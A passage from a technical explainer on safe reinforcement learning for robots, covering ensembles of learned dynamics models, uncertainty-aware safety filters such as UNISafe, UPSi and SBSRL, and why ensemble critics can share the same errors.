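The disagreement had an AUROC of 0.60 for identifying collision states, compared with 0.97 for the trained network. Wang proposes checking this score on held-out data before using any signal as a safety penalty, and rejecting signals that score below 0.65. This check would have excluded the harmful penalty, but it requires recorded collisions of the relevant kind. A designer whose data contain no glass doors could approve a signal that fails to identify collisions with them.

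## Ensembles of learned dynamics models in safe reinforcement learning

A robot can also judge danger by simulating what would happen next. Engineers train a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, instead of a critic that returns a risk. A program feeds each prediction back into the model to simulate many steps, and a rule or classifier checks the simulated states for failures. The robot can assess plans it has never tried, but these may lead to states outside the training data, where the simulation may be wrong. Designers therefore train several dynamics models and treat their disagreement as a sign that the simulation has become unreliable.

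### Simulating with several models

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) set the pattern with PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Each network $m$ trains on its own bootstrap sample of the record and returns a Gaussian distribution over the next state:

$$s_{t+1}\sim\mathcal N\left(\mu_m(s_t,a_t),\,\Sigma_m(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

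The covariance $\Sigma_m$ is the network's estimate of the randomness in the next state, while differences between the means $\mu_m$ indicate uncertainty from limited data. To score a plan, PETS simulates it many times, drawing the next states from the networks, and averages the rewards. It searches for the plan with the best average, carries out the first action and plans again. With a cost signal, the same simulations can also estimate risk. If 30 of 100 simulated runs of a plan contain a crash, the estimated risk is 0.3.

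The result depends on how the program chooses between the networks. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) explain in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* that it usually picks one at random at every step. Suppose that one network predicts that a robot on a slippery floor will drift 1 centimetre to the left per step, another predicts the same drift to the right, and a wall stands 10 centimetres to the left. If each simulated run keeps to one network for ten steps, half of the runs hit the wall. If the program picks again at each step, only 1 run in 1,024 hits the wall, because it must pick the first network ten times in a row.

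Switching between networks can also make a system look more random than it is, as in a random-walk experiment that Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues describe. Their alternative, Infoprop, removes the networks' disagreement from the simulated motion and records it separately. The simulation stops when the uncertainty of one step, or the total over all steps so far, exceeds a threshold. A one-wheeled robot trained in such simulations raced better than a conventional controller after 11 minutes of real driving.

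### Penalties, forbidden regions and agreement on safety

Two methods from 2020 use a dynamics ensemble to learn from a fixed record. MOPO, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues, subtracts an uncertainty $u$ from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

In practice, MOPO's $u$ is the largest noise level that any of the networks predicts, which Seo and colleagues classify as aleatoric uncertainty. Other methods use the networks' disagreement instead. MOReL, by Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, compares the networks' predicted next states. If any two differ by more than a threshold, the simulated run ends in an artificial state with a large penalty, so the policy learns to avoid that region.

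A penalty allows the policy to accept uncertainty in exchange for reward. Suppose a shortcut earns 10, a detour earns 4, and $u$ is 0.5 on the shortcut and 0 on the detour. With $\lambda=10$, the shortcut is worth 5 after the penalty, so the robot takes it. A threshold of 0.3 on $u$ would rule out the shortcut regardless of its reward.

Designers can also require the policy $\pi$ to be safe under every sampled model $f^m$:

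$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d\qquad\text{for all } m$$

Here $J_c$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the limit. If four models predict no crash and a fifth predicts a certain crash, the mean risk is 0.2, which a limit of 0.3 would allow, but the fifth model's predicted risk of 1 exceeds the limit. Disagreement about things that don't affect safety, such as how a curtain will move, does not count against the policy. This avoids the fault in Wang's planner, which steered towards predictable places even when they were close to obstacles.

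*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, an early version of this idea for camera images. LAMBDA samples several world models and uses the highest cost that any of them predicts. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the worst case over all plausible models is generally too hard to compute, and that the heuristics in LAMBDA and similar methods give up the theoretical guarantees.

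### The selection problem

All these methods rely on the models being right where they agree. Even if this holds for most plans, it may not hold for the plan the robot chooses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy searches for actions with high predicted returns and can therefore find and exploit regions where the model is wrong. Limiting disagreement narrows this search but doesn't end it, because a planner that looks for low predicted risk and low disagreement will also find cases where both are wrongly low.

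Suppose that many possible shortcuts all end in a crash. The models wrongly predict a low risk for 10 per cent of them, and in a tenth of those cases they also agree closely. A check on predicted risk then misses 10 per cent of the dangerous shortcuts, and a check on both risk and disagreement misses 1 per cent. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous shortcut passes is:

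| Dangerous shortcuts searched | Check on risk only | Check on risk and disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In a test on randomly chosen shortcuts, the combined check would catch 99 per cent of the dangerous ones. But a planner that compares 1,000 dangerous shortcuts will almost certainly find one that passes, and will choose it if it is quicker than every safe route. Similar plans tend to share errors, so in practice the chance of finding one would rise more slowly with the number of plans compared. However, a policy trained on simulated experience may search through far more than 1,000 plans.

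*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a general version of the problem. It calls a model exploitable if the model reverses the true order of at least one pair of policies. Over large sets of policies, any model that doesn't match the true ranking exactly is exploitable, except in trivial cases where all policies are equally good. A planner that uses an exploitable model won't necessarily crash, since the reversal may be tiny or involve policies that the planner never considers. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a model satisfies a looser condition that tolerates small errors.

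Some evidence suggests that short horizons help. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns in swinging up a two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. It suggests that the short horizon and replanning at every step limited exploitation of the model. But the comparison covers only one task, and a planner with a short horizon also misses dangers further ahead.

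More data does not always remove the errors that ensemble disagreement fails to detect. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes missing knowledge from model inadequacy, where the model's form cannot represent the real dynamics, so even the best fit is wrong. With enough data, all the networks may make similar wrong predictions, and a limit on disagreement would not stop the planner from using them.

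### Unfamiliar transitions to familiar states

Generative world models also tend to map unfamiliar futures back to familiar states, as when the model moved the simulated car from an unseen failure zone to a safe place. A detector that examines only the predicted state misses this error, even though the transition to that state is unlike any in the training data. Seo and colleagues address this weakness with a filter called UNISafe.

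UNISafe therefore measures uncertainty on transitions. After training the world model, Seo and colleagues train a separate ensemble of $K$ networks to predict the next internal state from the current internal state $z$ and action $a$. Each network returns a Gaussian distribution $p_k$. The uncertainty has the same form as the mutual information between critics, but with a different entropy, $H_2$:

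$$u=H_2\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\right)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H_2(p_k),\qquad H_2(p)=-\log\int p(x)^2\,dx$$

This form of entropy has an exact formula for mixtures of Gaussians, so the program does not have to estimate it by sampling.

The filter combines $u$ with the failure classifier's safety margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative for known failures:

$$\tilde\ell=\min\left\{\ell(z),\,\kappa(\epsilon-u)\right\}$$

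Here $\epsilon$ is the uncertainty threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive scale. With $\kappa=1$, $\epsilon=1$ and $u=1.4$, the combined margin is at most −0.4, even if the classifier rates the state as safe. UNISafe therefore treats an uncertain transition as a failure. Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction on held-out familiar runs, which limits how often the filter flags familiar transitions but doesn't limit how many dangerous ones it misses.

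A value function then carries this margin back to earlier states:

$$V_t=(1-\gamma)\,\tilde\ell_t+\gamma\min\left\{\tilde\ell_t,\,\max_{a}V_{t+1}\right\}$$

Because of the minimum, one bad future step lowers the current value, however good the later steps look. The value therefore drops even if the world model wrongly returns a failing car to a safe place, as long as the ensemble flags the jump. The maximum over actions gives the fallback policy, which takes over when the proposed action would lead to a value near or below zero.

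This maximum also introduces the selection problem, because the fallback policy searches for actions with high predicted safety. In Seo and colleagues' tests on a robot arm, a version without the uncertainty term overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions and proposed them as fallback actions.

Feature collapse can still hide the glass door. If the door and an open corridor have the same internal state, driving forward is a familiar transition. Seo and colleagues also assume that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear during operation, and a newly fitted door might violate that assumption.

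### Tests with a car and a robot arm

In the first test, the simulated car drove at a constant speed of 1 metre per second and could only steer. The training data consisted of 1,000 safe runs that never entered the failure zones. Seo and colleagues could calculate the true safety of every state and compared it with the filter's value function:

| Uncertainty measure | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states rejected | Balanced accuracy |
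|---|---|---|---|
| UNISafe's epistemic measure | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Same, threshold raised by 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Same, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Density of state and action | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Density of state only | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

The last two rows support measuring transitions. Both use the same kind of density model, but leaving out the action raised the share of unsafe states that the filter accepted from 13 to 44 per cent.

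Separating the kinds of uncertainty made much less difference than the choice of threshold. Seo and colleagues use "total uncertainty" to mean the variance of the networks' mean predictions, which many other papers count as epistemic. UNISafe's measure differs mainly in that it is based on disagreement relative to the noise that the networks predict. Raising the threshold by 0.3, by contrast, made the filter accept 57 per cent of unsafe states.

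The test also favours novelty detection because the failure zones were the places missing from the data. A filter that treats everything unfamiliar as dangerous is right in this test, but in the corridor it would also stop the robot at something harmless, such as a freshly painted wall.

The second test was harder. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model trained on 3,000 runs, some of them failures, with images from two cameras. Seo and colleagues then applied each filter to the same task policy from 1,000 random starting positions:

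| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Known failures only | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| With epistemic uncertainty | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |
| With total uncertainty | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |
| With aleatoric uncertainty | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 39% |

Adding epistemic uncertainty to a filter that recognised only known failures cut failures by a third. Using total uncertainty instead gave slightly fewer failures, but left 28 per cent of runs unfinished, with neither success nor failure. Among finished runs, the filter with total uncertainty failed in 25 per cent and the one with epistemic uncertainty in 22 per cent, so the apparent advantage of total uncertainty came from the unfinished runs.

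The world model's average error per run was about 60 both without a filter and with the filter for known failures. It fell to 43 when the filter used epistemic uncertainty, so the filter kept the arm where the model worked better. Conservative training losses were no substitute for measuring uncertainty, since two methods that used them without measuring it failed in 33 and 41 per cent of runs.

UNISafe also reduced failures on a real robot arm playing Jenga, when the researchers replayed 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. One run in five still failed in the simulated test, however. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a world model can be wrong on familiar transitions, and a limit on uncertainty does not catch those errors.

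### Learning a filter while collecting data

UNISafe learns from a fixed record, so its blind spots remain after training. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, let the robot collect new data as it learns. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, repeats four steps:

1. Train an ensemble of dynamics models on the data collected so far.
2. Train a safety filter in simulation, counting both real failures and excessive uncertainty as failures.
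3. Train the task policy with this filter in place, and let it act in the real environment.
4. Add the new data to the record and start again.

The filter is itself a policy that chooses a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions in each state. The robot then takes the allowed action closest to the one the task policy proposed. The filter receives a reward of 1 for every simulated step without a failure. A failure ends the run with a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 if $\gamma=0.99$. A small extra penalty discourages boundaries that forbid more actions than necessary.

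Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal, and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state dimensions. It had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods they compared it with, and at most one failure per run on the cart. The area in which the models agreed grew until it included the goal, which was far from the initial data. On the walker, performance stagnated, and they suggest that the method has trouble extending this area efficiently when the state has many dimensions.

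Collecting data partly solves the selection problem. If the filter exploits an error in the model, the robot visits the states where the model is wrong, and the next model is trained on what happened. A simulated walker can fall and be corrected this way, but the correction may come too late for a robot that must not crash even once. Eisele and colleagues state that safety carries over to the real environment only as far as the model is accurate throughout the region classified as certain.

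### Reachable sets within the certain region

In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) aim to prove safety. Their filter, UPSi, plans several steps ahead before each action and calculates a tube around the predicted path that should contain every state the system could reach. It then looks for the plan whose first action is closest to the proposed one, while requiring the tube to avoid all failures, stay where the ensemble is certain, and end in a region where the system can remain safe.

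For a single state dimension, UPSi's measure of certainty is

$$g=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}+\sigma^2_{\text{disagreement}}}$$

and a state counts as certain if $g$ is at least a threshold such as 0.9. The predicted noise variance must then be at least nine times the variance due to disagreement. It follows that networks which predict a lot of noise may disagree widely and still count as certain. The extra noise widens the tube, however, so the filter becomes stricter in another way.

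Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues prove that the tube contains every reachable state, assuming that the networks' predictions in the certain region are correct on average and don't underestimate the noise. The designer must also know limits on how sharply the dynamics and the noise can change. The theorem thus assumes premise 3, that predictions are right where uncertainty is low. In a simulated test, 100,000 runs of a cart and pole all stayed inside the tube, but the ensemble had trained on 30,000 runs and the researchers knew the required limits.

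The version they tested as a complete filter is simpler, and they say the changes "break the formal guarantees". It leaves out the allowance for approximation errors and requires only the centre of the tube to stay in the certain region. On a simulated drone, the tube covered just 40 per cent of the predicted distribution. When the filter finds no valid plan, it follows the last one it found, and when that runs out, it lets the policy's action through unfiltered.

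UPSi had fewer constraint violations than XMPSC, an earlier filter that uses an ensemble of dynamics models but sets no limit on uncertainty. The difference was larger on the cart and the drone than on a simpler pendulum. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues think this is because planners can exploit model errors more easily in systems with more dimensions. On the cart, UPSi failed to find a plan in 0.75 per cent of training steps, compared with 7.15 per cent for XMPSC.

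The UPSi filter is still far too slow for a real drone. Finding a plan took 0.04 to 0.10 seconds on the pendulum but 10 to 26 seconds on the drone. After training, UPSi changed 81 to 100 per cent of the drone policy's actions, although many of the changes may have been small.

### Safety under every sampled model

Vignola and colleagues prove a guarantee for policies that meet the cost limit under every sampled model. Their method, SBSRL (sampling-based safe reinforcement learning), draws $M$ possible dynamics from a Gaussian process before learning starts. As data arrive, it clips each sample to the range that the data still allow. In every episode, the policy must satisfy

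$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta_\zeta\qquad\text{for } m=1,\dots,M$$

If at least one sample is within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics in every state dimension, a policy that is safe under all the samples is also safe in reality, because the margin $\Delta_\zeta$ covers the remaining error. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the expected cost then stays within the limit in every episode. The limit applies to the average cost, so individual runs may still end in a crash.

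The number of samples needed is

$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is a lower bound on the chance that one sample is close enough to the truth. This chance shrinks exponentially with the number of state dimensions. If it were 1 in 100 for each of four dimensions, $q$ would be $10^{-8}$, and $\delta=0.05$ would require about 300 million samples. The required closeness is also extreme. Over 100 steps with a noise level of 0.1 and a cost of up to 1 per step, a margin of 1 allows an error of only 0.000005 in each of the four dimensions. Vignola and colleagues describe their bound as conservative and found that far fewer samples gave safe policies in practice.

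The theorem also requires a bound, known in advance, on how large and how irregular the difference between the true dynamics and an initial model can be. At least one policy must be safe under all the dynamics that this bound allows. For the corridor robot, the allowed dynamics would have to include the possibility that driving into an apparently open passage stops the robot abruptly.

In simulation with Gaussian processes, SBSRL kept within the cost limit in every episode on two tasks, over five runs each. A version that enforced the limit only under the average model exceeded it on both tasks. The same principle worked on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres, making 60 decisions per second. Vignola and colleagues pretrained a neural ensemble on recorded drives and enforced the limit across the whole ensemble. The car stayed within the limit throughout all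 three runs, while a version that averaged its critics incurred higher costs during learning.

### Guarantees for neural ensembles

The proof for SBSRL does not apply to the race car. It requires a known probability that one of the sampled models is close to the true dynamics, and the Gaussian process provides that probability. No comparable result provides it for a few neural networks trained on the same recorded drives. If all the networks predict that the way is clear, requiring safety under every one of them gives no more protection than requiring it under one.

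UPSi's theorem about reachable states applies to neural ensembles only where their predictions meet its assumptions. Designers can check this against held-out data in places the robot has visited, but not in unvisited places where the networks happen to agree. Even if the assumptions held there, the simplified filter would not have the guarantee. Dyna-SAuR has no formal guarantee, as Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues acknowledge, because it learns its filter from a limited number of simulated runs.

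## When ensemble members make the same mistake

Premise 3 holds that a critic's risk prediction is right wherever its uncertainty is low. For an ensemble, this means that the members are correct whenever they agree. The spread of their predictions cannot confirm this, because it measures only how much the members differ from each other, not how far they are from the true risk. Their agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct when they share more of their error.

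### Correlated errors

Suppose that each member's risk estimate differs from the true risk by a random error with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, and that the errors of any two members have correlation $r$. Such an error behaves like the sum of two parts:

$$e_m=u+v_m,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(u)=r\,s^2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(v_m)=(1-r)\,s^2$$

The part $u$ is the same for all $M$ members, and each member has its own independent $v_m$. The common part cancels out of every difference between members, so it never reaches the spread. It also survives averaging, which shrinks only the separate parts:

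$$\underbrace{s^2(1-r)}_{\text{expected squared spread}}\qquad\qquad \underbrace{s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right)}_{\text{error variance of the mean}}$$

(The expression on the left is exact if the spread divides by $M-1$ instead of $M$.) Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl (2020), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles*, give an equivalent form of the expression on the right, and note that averaging brings no benefit when the errors are perfectly correlated. With $s=0.2$, the typical values are:

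| Correlation | Spread | Error of the mean, 5 members | Error of the mean, 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the spread of five critics is 0.06, but their mean is typically wrong by 0.19. An error of that size can turn a true risk of 0.45 into an estimate of 0.26, which is below a risk threshold of 0.3, while the spread is below an uncertainty threshold of 0.1. Training 45 more critics lowers the typical error only from 0.192 to 0.190. With five critics, the spread understates the error of the mean whenever the correlation is above about 0.44.

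Correlations this high do occur. *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (2023) trained 30 networks to model how atoms interact, each from different initial weights, and compared their errors on 1,000 held-out configurations of a liquid. The average correlation was 0.85. By the formulas above, the mean of such an ensemble is typically wrong by 2.4 times its spread, even on inputs similar to its training data.

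### Errors that no spread contains

Correlation describes errors that vary from case to case. Members can also share a constant bias $b$, which adds $b^2$ to the mean squared error and nothing to the spread. *DICE* (2021) gives the general decomposition of an ensemble's error into bias, variance and covariance. If five critics return values between 0.01 and 0.03 at a glass door where the correct value is 0.64, they are all wrong by about 0.62, but their spread is less than 0.01. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) gives an example from finance, where almost all the derivative models that Wall Street used failed together in the 2008 crisis.

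Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, produced such an error on purpose. They trained ten networks on a curve that oscillates quickly on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. Regularisation kept all the networks from following the oscillations, so they agreed on the same wrong curve and their spread was low. The networks also predicted a noise level, which rose to account for the misfit. A designer reading the two numbers would have wrongly concluded that the left side was noisy and well understood. Bootstrapped ensembles did not solve the problem and still underestimated the total uncertainty.

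*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) compared familiar and novel inputs on which single networks were equally uncertain. The ensemble's spread was not higher on the novel inputs, though it should have been if it measured missing knowledge. The spread would then add little at the glass door, where each critic may be confident by itself.

### What the members have in common

Ensemble members usually differ only in their initial weights and in the order or sample of their data. They share the rest of their training setup, and any part of it can cause them all to make the same mistake.

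Ensemble members can make the same mistake because they learn from the same record, which may be misleading. Suppose that a supervisor stops the corridor robot whenever a pallet truck comes close. The record then contains hundreds of encounters with pallet trucks and no collisions, so every critic learns that pallet trucks are harmless. Training each critic on a different resample doesn't help, because no resample contains a failure that the record lacks. Kahn and colleagues avoided this problem with their quadrotor by recording a collision whenever the pilot took over. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) describes the same effect in machine maintenance. An operator who dislikes risk replaces machines early, so even a very large record contains little data on how worn machines behave.

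The labels can be wrong too. A robot that detects collisions with a switch near the floor records a cost of 0 when its upper body hits the edge of a table. More data makes this worse because each new collision is recorded as another safe approach to a table, and the critics agree more closely.

Some errors come from the design of the network. A critic that receives one camera image at a time cannot distinguish an approaching forklift from one backing away. Every member learns roughly the average risk of the two cases, which is too low for the approaching forklift.

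To save computation, designers often build all the members on one pretrained encoder. If that encoder suffers from feature collapse at the glass door, all the members miss the door.

Ensemble members can also make the same mistake because temporal-difference training gives them a common target. If critics disagree about the next state but all train towards one target, their disagreement doesn't carry back to the state before it, as at the junction before the unseen bridge. Researchers have studied this source of error most closely, and designers can change it with a few lines of code.

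### Independent and shared targets

*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) examines training targets for critics in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed dataset and cannot correct its mistakes by trying again (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022, *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*). These critics estimate future reward, so a cautious estimate is a low one. A common cautious estimate is the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation.

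Designers can apply this deduction only after training, or include it in the targets as well. Let $R$ be the reward of a recorded step and $x'$ the next state together with the action that the policy takes there. The two kinds of target are

$$\text{independent: } y_m=R+\gamma\,\hat Q_m(x'),\qquad \text{shared: } y=R+\gamma\left(\bar Q(x')-\sigma(x')\right)$$

Ghasemipour and colleagues found that most methods used shared targets. These look like the safer choice, because the caution enters at every step.

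Their theorem compares the results for infinitely wide networks, whose training has an exact mathematical description, and for a fixed policy. It uses a matrix $C$. The entry in row $p$ and column $q$ is the change in the estimate at the next state of recorded step $p$ when the target of step $q$ rises by 1. Let $\delta_m$ be the part of member $m$'s estimates at the next states that is left over from its random initial weights. After many rounds of training, the cautious estimate lies below the plain one by a penalty of

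$$\text{independent: }\sqrt{\mathbb E\left[(B\,\delta_m)^2\right]},\qquad \text{shared: } B\,\sqrt{\mathbb E\left[\delta_m^2\right]},\qquad B=1+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\dots$$

where the squares and roots apply to each entry separately. The matrix $B$ carries errors back through the recorded steps. With independent targets, training carries back each member's own error, and the standard deviation comes last. A standard deviation cannot be negative, so the penalty never raises the estimate. With shared targets, the standard deviations come first and training carries them back. Since $C$ can have negative entries, the result can be negative, and the penalty becomes a bonus.

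This can happen with two next states, A and B. The members' leftovers are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 at A and 0.1 at B. The discount is 0.5, and because of how the network generalises, raising the target that contains A by 1 lowers the estimate at B by 1. Shared targets deduct $0.5\times1$ for the uncertainty at A, which raises the estimate at B by 0.5. After the deduction of 0.1 for B itself, the cautious estimate is still 0.4 too high. With independent targets, the standard deviation at B is $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.1^2}\approx0.51$, which lowers the cautious estimate by that amount.

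Ghasemipour and colleagues checked that this can happen outside the theorem's idealised networks. They used linear critics with 30 state and 30 action dimensions, and generated five random episodes of five steps each. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random seeds and excluded runs in which training could diverge. In 221 runs, the penalty turned into a bonus for at least one next state. This is a poor guide to how often the flaw would occur on real robots, since these critics had only 25 recorded steps for 60 input dimensions, but it shows that the flaw can occur without a carefully constructed case.

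The proof also shows why shared targets make the spread less useful as a flag. The standard deviation at a state is always $\sqrt{\mathbb E[\delta_m^2]}$, however long training lasts. It reflects what the initial weights left over at that state and does not include disagreement about what comes later. In a second experiment, an agent moved steadily to the right along a line, and the researchers removed all data from the middle third. With independent targets, the spread was narrow to the right of the gap but wide inside it and to its left, where data were plentiful but the agent was heading for the gap. A robot needs this advance warning to brake. In this simple problem, the shared targets also gave a reasonable lower bound on the value, so they do not always fail.

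### From reward to risk

For a safety critic, a cautious designer adds the standard deviation to the estimated risk instead of subtracting it, so the shared target for a step without a violation becomes $\gamma(\bar Q+\sigma)$. The same algebra applies to the added margin. Where the margin turns negative, the "cautious" estimate is lower than the plain one, and the filter may pass an action that it would have blocked without any allowance for uncertainty.

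This is an inference from the theorem, since Ghasemipour and colleagues did not test safety critics and their proof assumes episodes that never end, whereas a violation ends an episode for a safety critic. Shared cautious targets may more often overestimate risk. In *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) trained ten critics to control simulated buses and used the lowest of the ten estimates in a shared target. The critics underestimated the reward by 673 on average. When the target used the mean of the ten instead, they overestimated it by 16. A safety critic would use the highest of ten risk estimates, which would probably make the robot brake too often. A designer who expects this error could easily overlook the states where shared targets underestimate risk.

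### How much separate targets help

Ghasemipour and colleagues built a method called MSG (model standard-deviation gradients) on independent targets. The hardest tests used recordings of a simulated four-legged robot running along arbitrary paths in a maze. From these, the agent had to learn to reach the opposite corner, with a reward only near the goal. IQL was the strongest earlier method on these mazes, and each maze came with two datasets:

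| Task | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, "play" data | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium maze, "diverse" data | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large maze, "play" data | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large maze, "diverse" data | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Versions with shared targets failed completely on these mazes with both 4 and 64 critics, although their code differed from MSG's in only two lines. On easier running tasks, subtracting the standard deviation in a shared target did worse than using a single critic. Using the critics' minimum as the shared target matched MSG with 4 critics, but with 64 its performance dropped in 7 of 12 settings.

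RE-SAC gives a reason for caution about this remedy. Zhang and colleagues trained agents that could collect new data, and varied how much of each critic's target came from its own estimate, with the rest coming from the minimum over all critics. The final rewards, averaged over five runs, went in opposite directions on two simulated robots:

| Share of own estimate | Ant (four legs) | HalfCheetah (two legs) |
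|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14,045 | 4,199 |
| 25% | 8,929 | 8,170 |
| 50% | 5,375 | 12,311 |
| 75% | 4,564 | 13,157 |
| 100% | −11 | 16,609 |

Fully independent targets worked best on HalfCheetah but collapsed on Ant in every run. Some other settings produced rewards above 20,000 on Ant in one run and almost nothing in another. Independent targets preserve disagreement between critics, but they also remove a check on overestimated values, which can make training unstable. These experiments measured reward, not how often the critics agreed on a wrong value.

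Separate targets also don't correct errors that come from shared data, labels, architectures or encoders. When Ghasemipour and colleagues used recordings of only expert behaviour, MSG needed an extra term that lowers the value of unrecorded actions, because an ensemble cannot be trained to recognise bad actions without examples of them. A safety critic trained on data without accidents has the same problem.

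### Cheap substitutes for separate networks

Training 64 separate critics ran at about a ninth of the speed of training one. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tried three cheaper designs from image classification:

- A multi-head network has one common body and a separate output layer for each member.
- A multi-input, multi-output network takes several copies of the input and returns one prediction for each.
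- A batch ensemble uses the same weight matrices for all members and gives each member its own scaling factors.

With 64 members, the multi-head version ran at 88 per cent of the speed of a single critic. On the running tasks, the batch ensemble did best of the three. On the mazes, all three were very unreliable and failed with most settings, even though they used independent targets.

A plausible explanation is that members that share most of their weights also share most of their errors, but the experiments did not measure how correlated the errors were. There is still demand for a substitute that takes less computation than a full ensemble, and *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is also motivated by this need. For a safety critic, the maze results suggest testing any substitute on the hardest available task, because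 the easy ones did not reveal the problem.

### Pushing the critics apart

Designers can also train critics to give different estimates. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) starts with a method that takes the minimum of many critics' estimates, and finds that it sometimes needs as many as 500 critics. The paper traces this need to the critics' slopes, meaning how each estimate changes with the action.

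Suppose that the corridor robot's action consists of a speed and a steering angle, and that it has only ever made gentle turns. Five critics agree on the recorded actions. In all five, the risk rises with speed and hardly changes with steering. They will then also agree that a sharp turn is safe, although it could tip the robot over. In general, if the critics agree at a recorded action $a$, their variance at a distance $k$ in the direction $w$ is approximately

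$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\hat Q_m(a+kw)\right)\approx k^2\,w^\top\,\mathrm{Var}\left(\nabla_a\hat Q_m\right)w$$

where $\nabla_a\hat Q_m$ is the slope of critic $m$. If the slopes all point the same way, there is at least one direction in which the variance stays small, and a policy that searches for good actions can find it.

An and colleagues' method, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), adds a loss term that penalises critics for having similar slopes at the recorded actions. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, EDAC needed fewer than 50 critics, where the plain method needed 200 to 500. Averaged over 18 running and hopping datasets, EDAC scored 85.2 and the plain method 84.5, so the main gain was in computation. The score difference was larger on a small dataset of 5,000 steps of a robotic hand manipulating a pen, where EDAC scored 52.1 and the plain method 9.5.

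These results are hard to reconcile with those of Ghasemipour and colleagues, who found that a shared minimum often got worse with more critics. EDAC still trains all its critics towards one shared target, so that source of correlation remains. It also diversifies only the critics' responses to actions, whereas the glass door presents an unfamiliar state in which the robot takes its usual action of driving forward. Errors from wrong labels also remain, since the critics must still fit those labels at every recorded action. The size of the spread depends partly on the weight the designer chooses for the new term.

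### Different networks and different data

Giving the members different architectures seems a more natural way to avoid shared errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) measured the effect on 17 models that answer questions about images. The average correlation between two models in which questions they got right or wrong was 0.67 within a family of related models and 0.53 between families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

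If the same correlations applied to the errors of five critics, mixing families would raise the expected spread by about 19 per cent and reduce the error of the mean by about 8 per cent, but most of the shared error would remain. Different architectures can help with the pretrained encoder if each member gets its own encoder. They cannot help with the forklift as long as every network receives only a single image, and all the networks still learn from the same bumper switch.

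Varying the training data may help even less than expected. The study of atomic interactions that found a correlation of 0.85 also tested eight more ensembles, each trained on a different sample of 5,000 configurations. The correlation was still about 0.88. All the samples came from one pool of 25,000 configurations of the same liquid, so they overlapped and had the same gaps. For a robot, drives recorded in another building would add more variety than another sample of drives from the same corridor.

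### Uncertainty sets instead of the minimum

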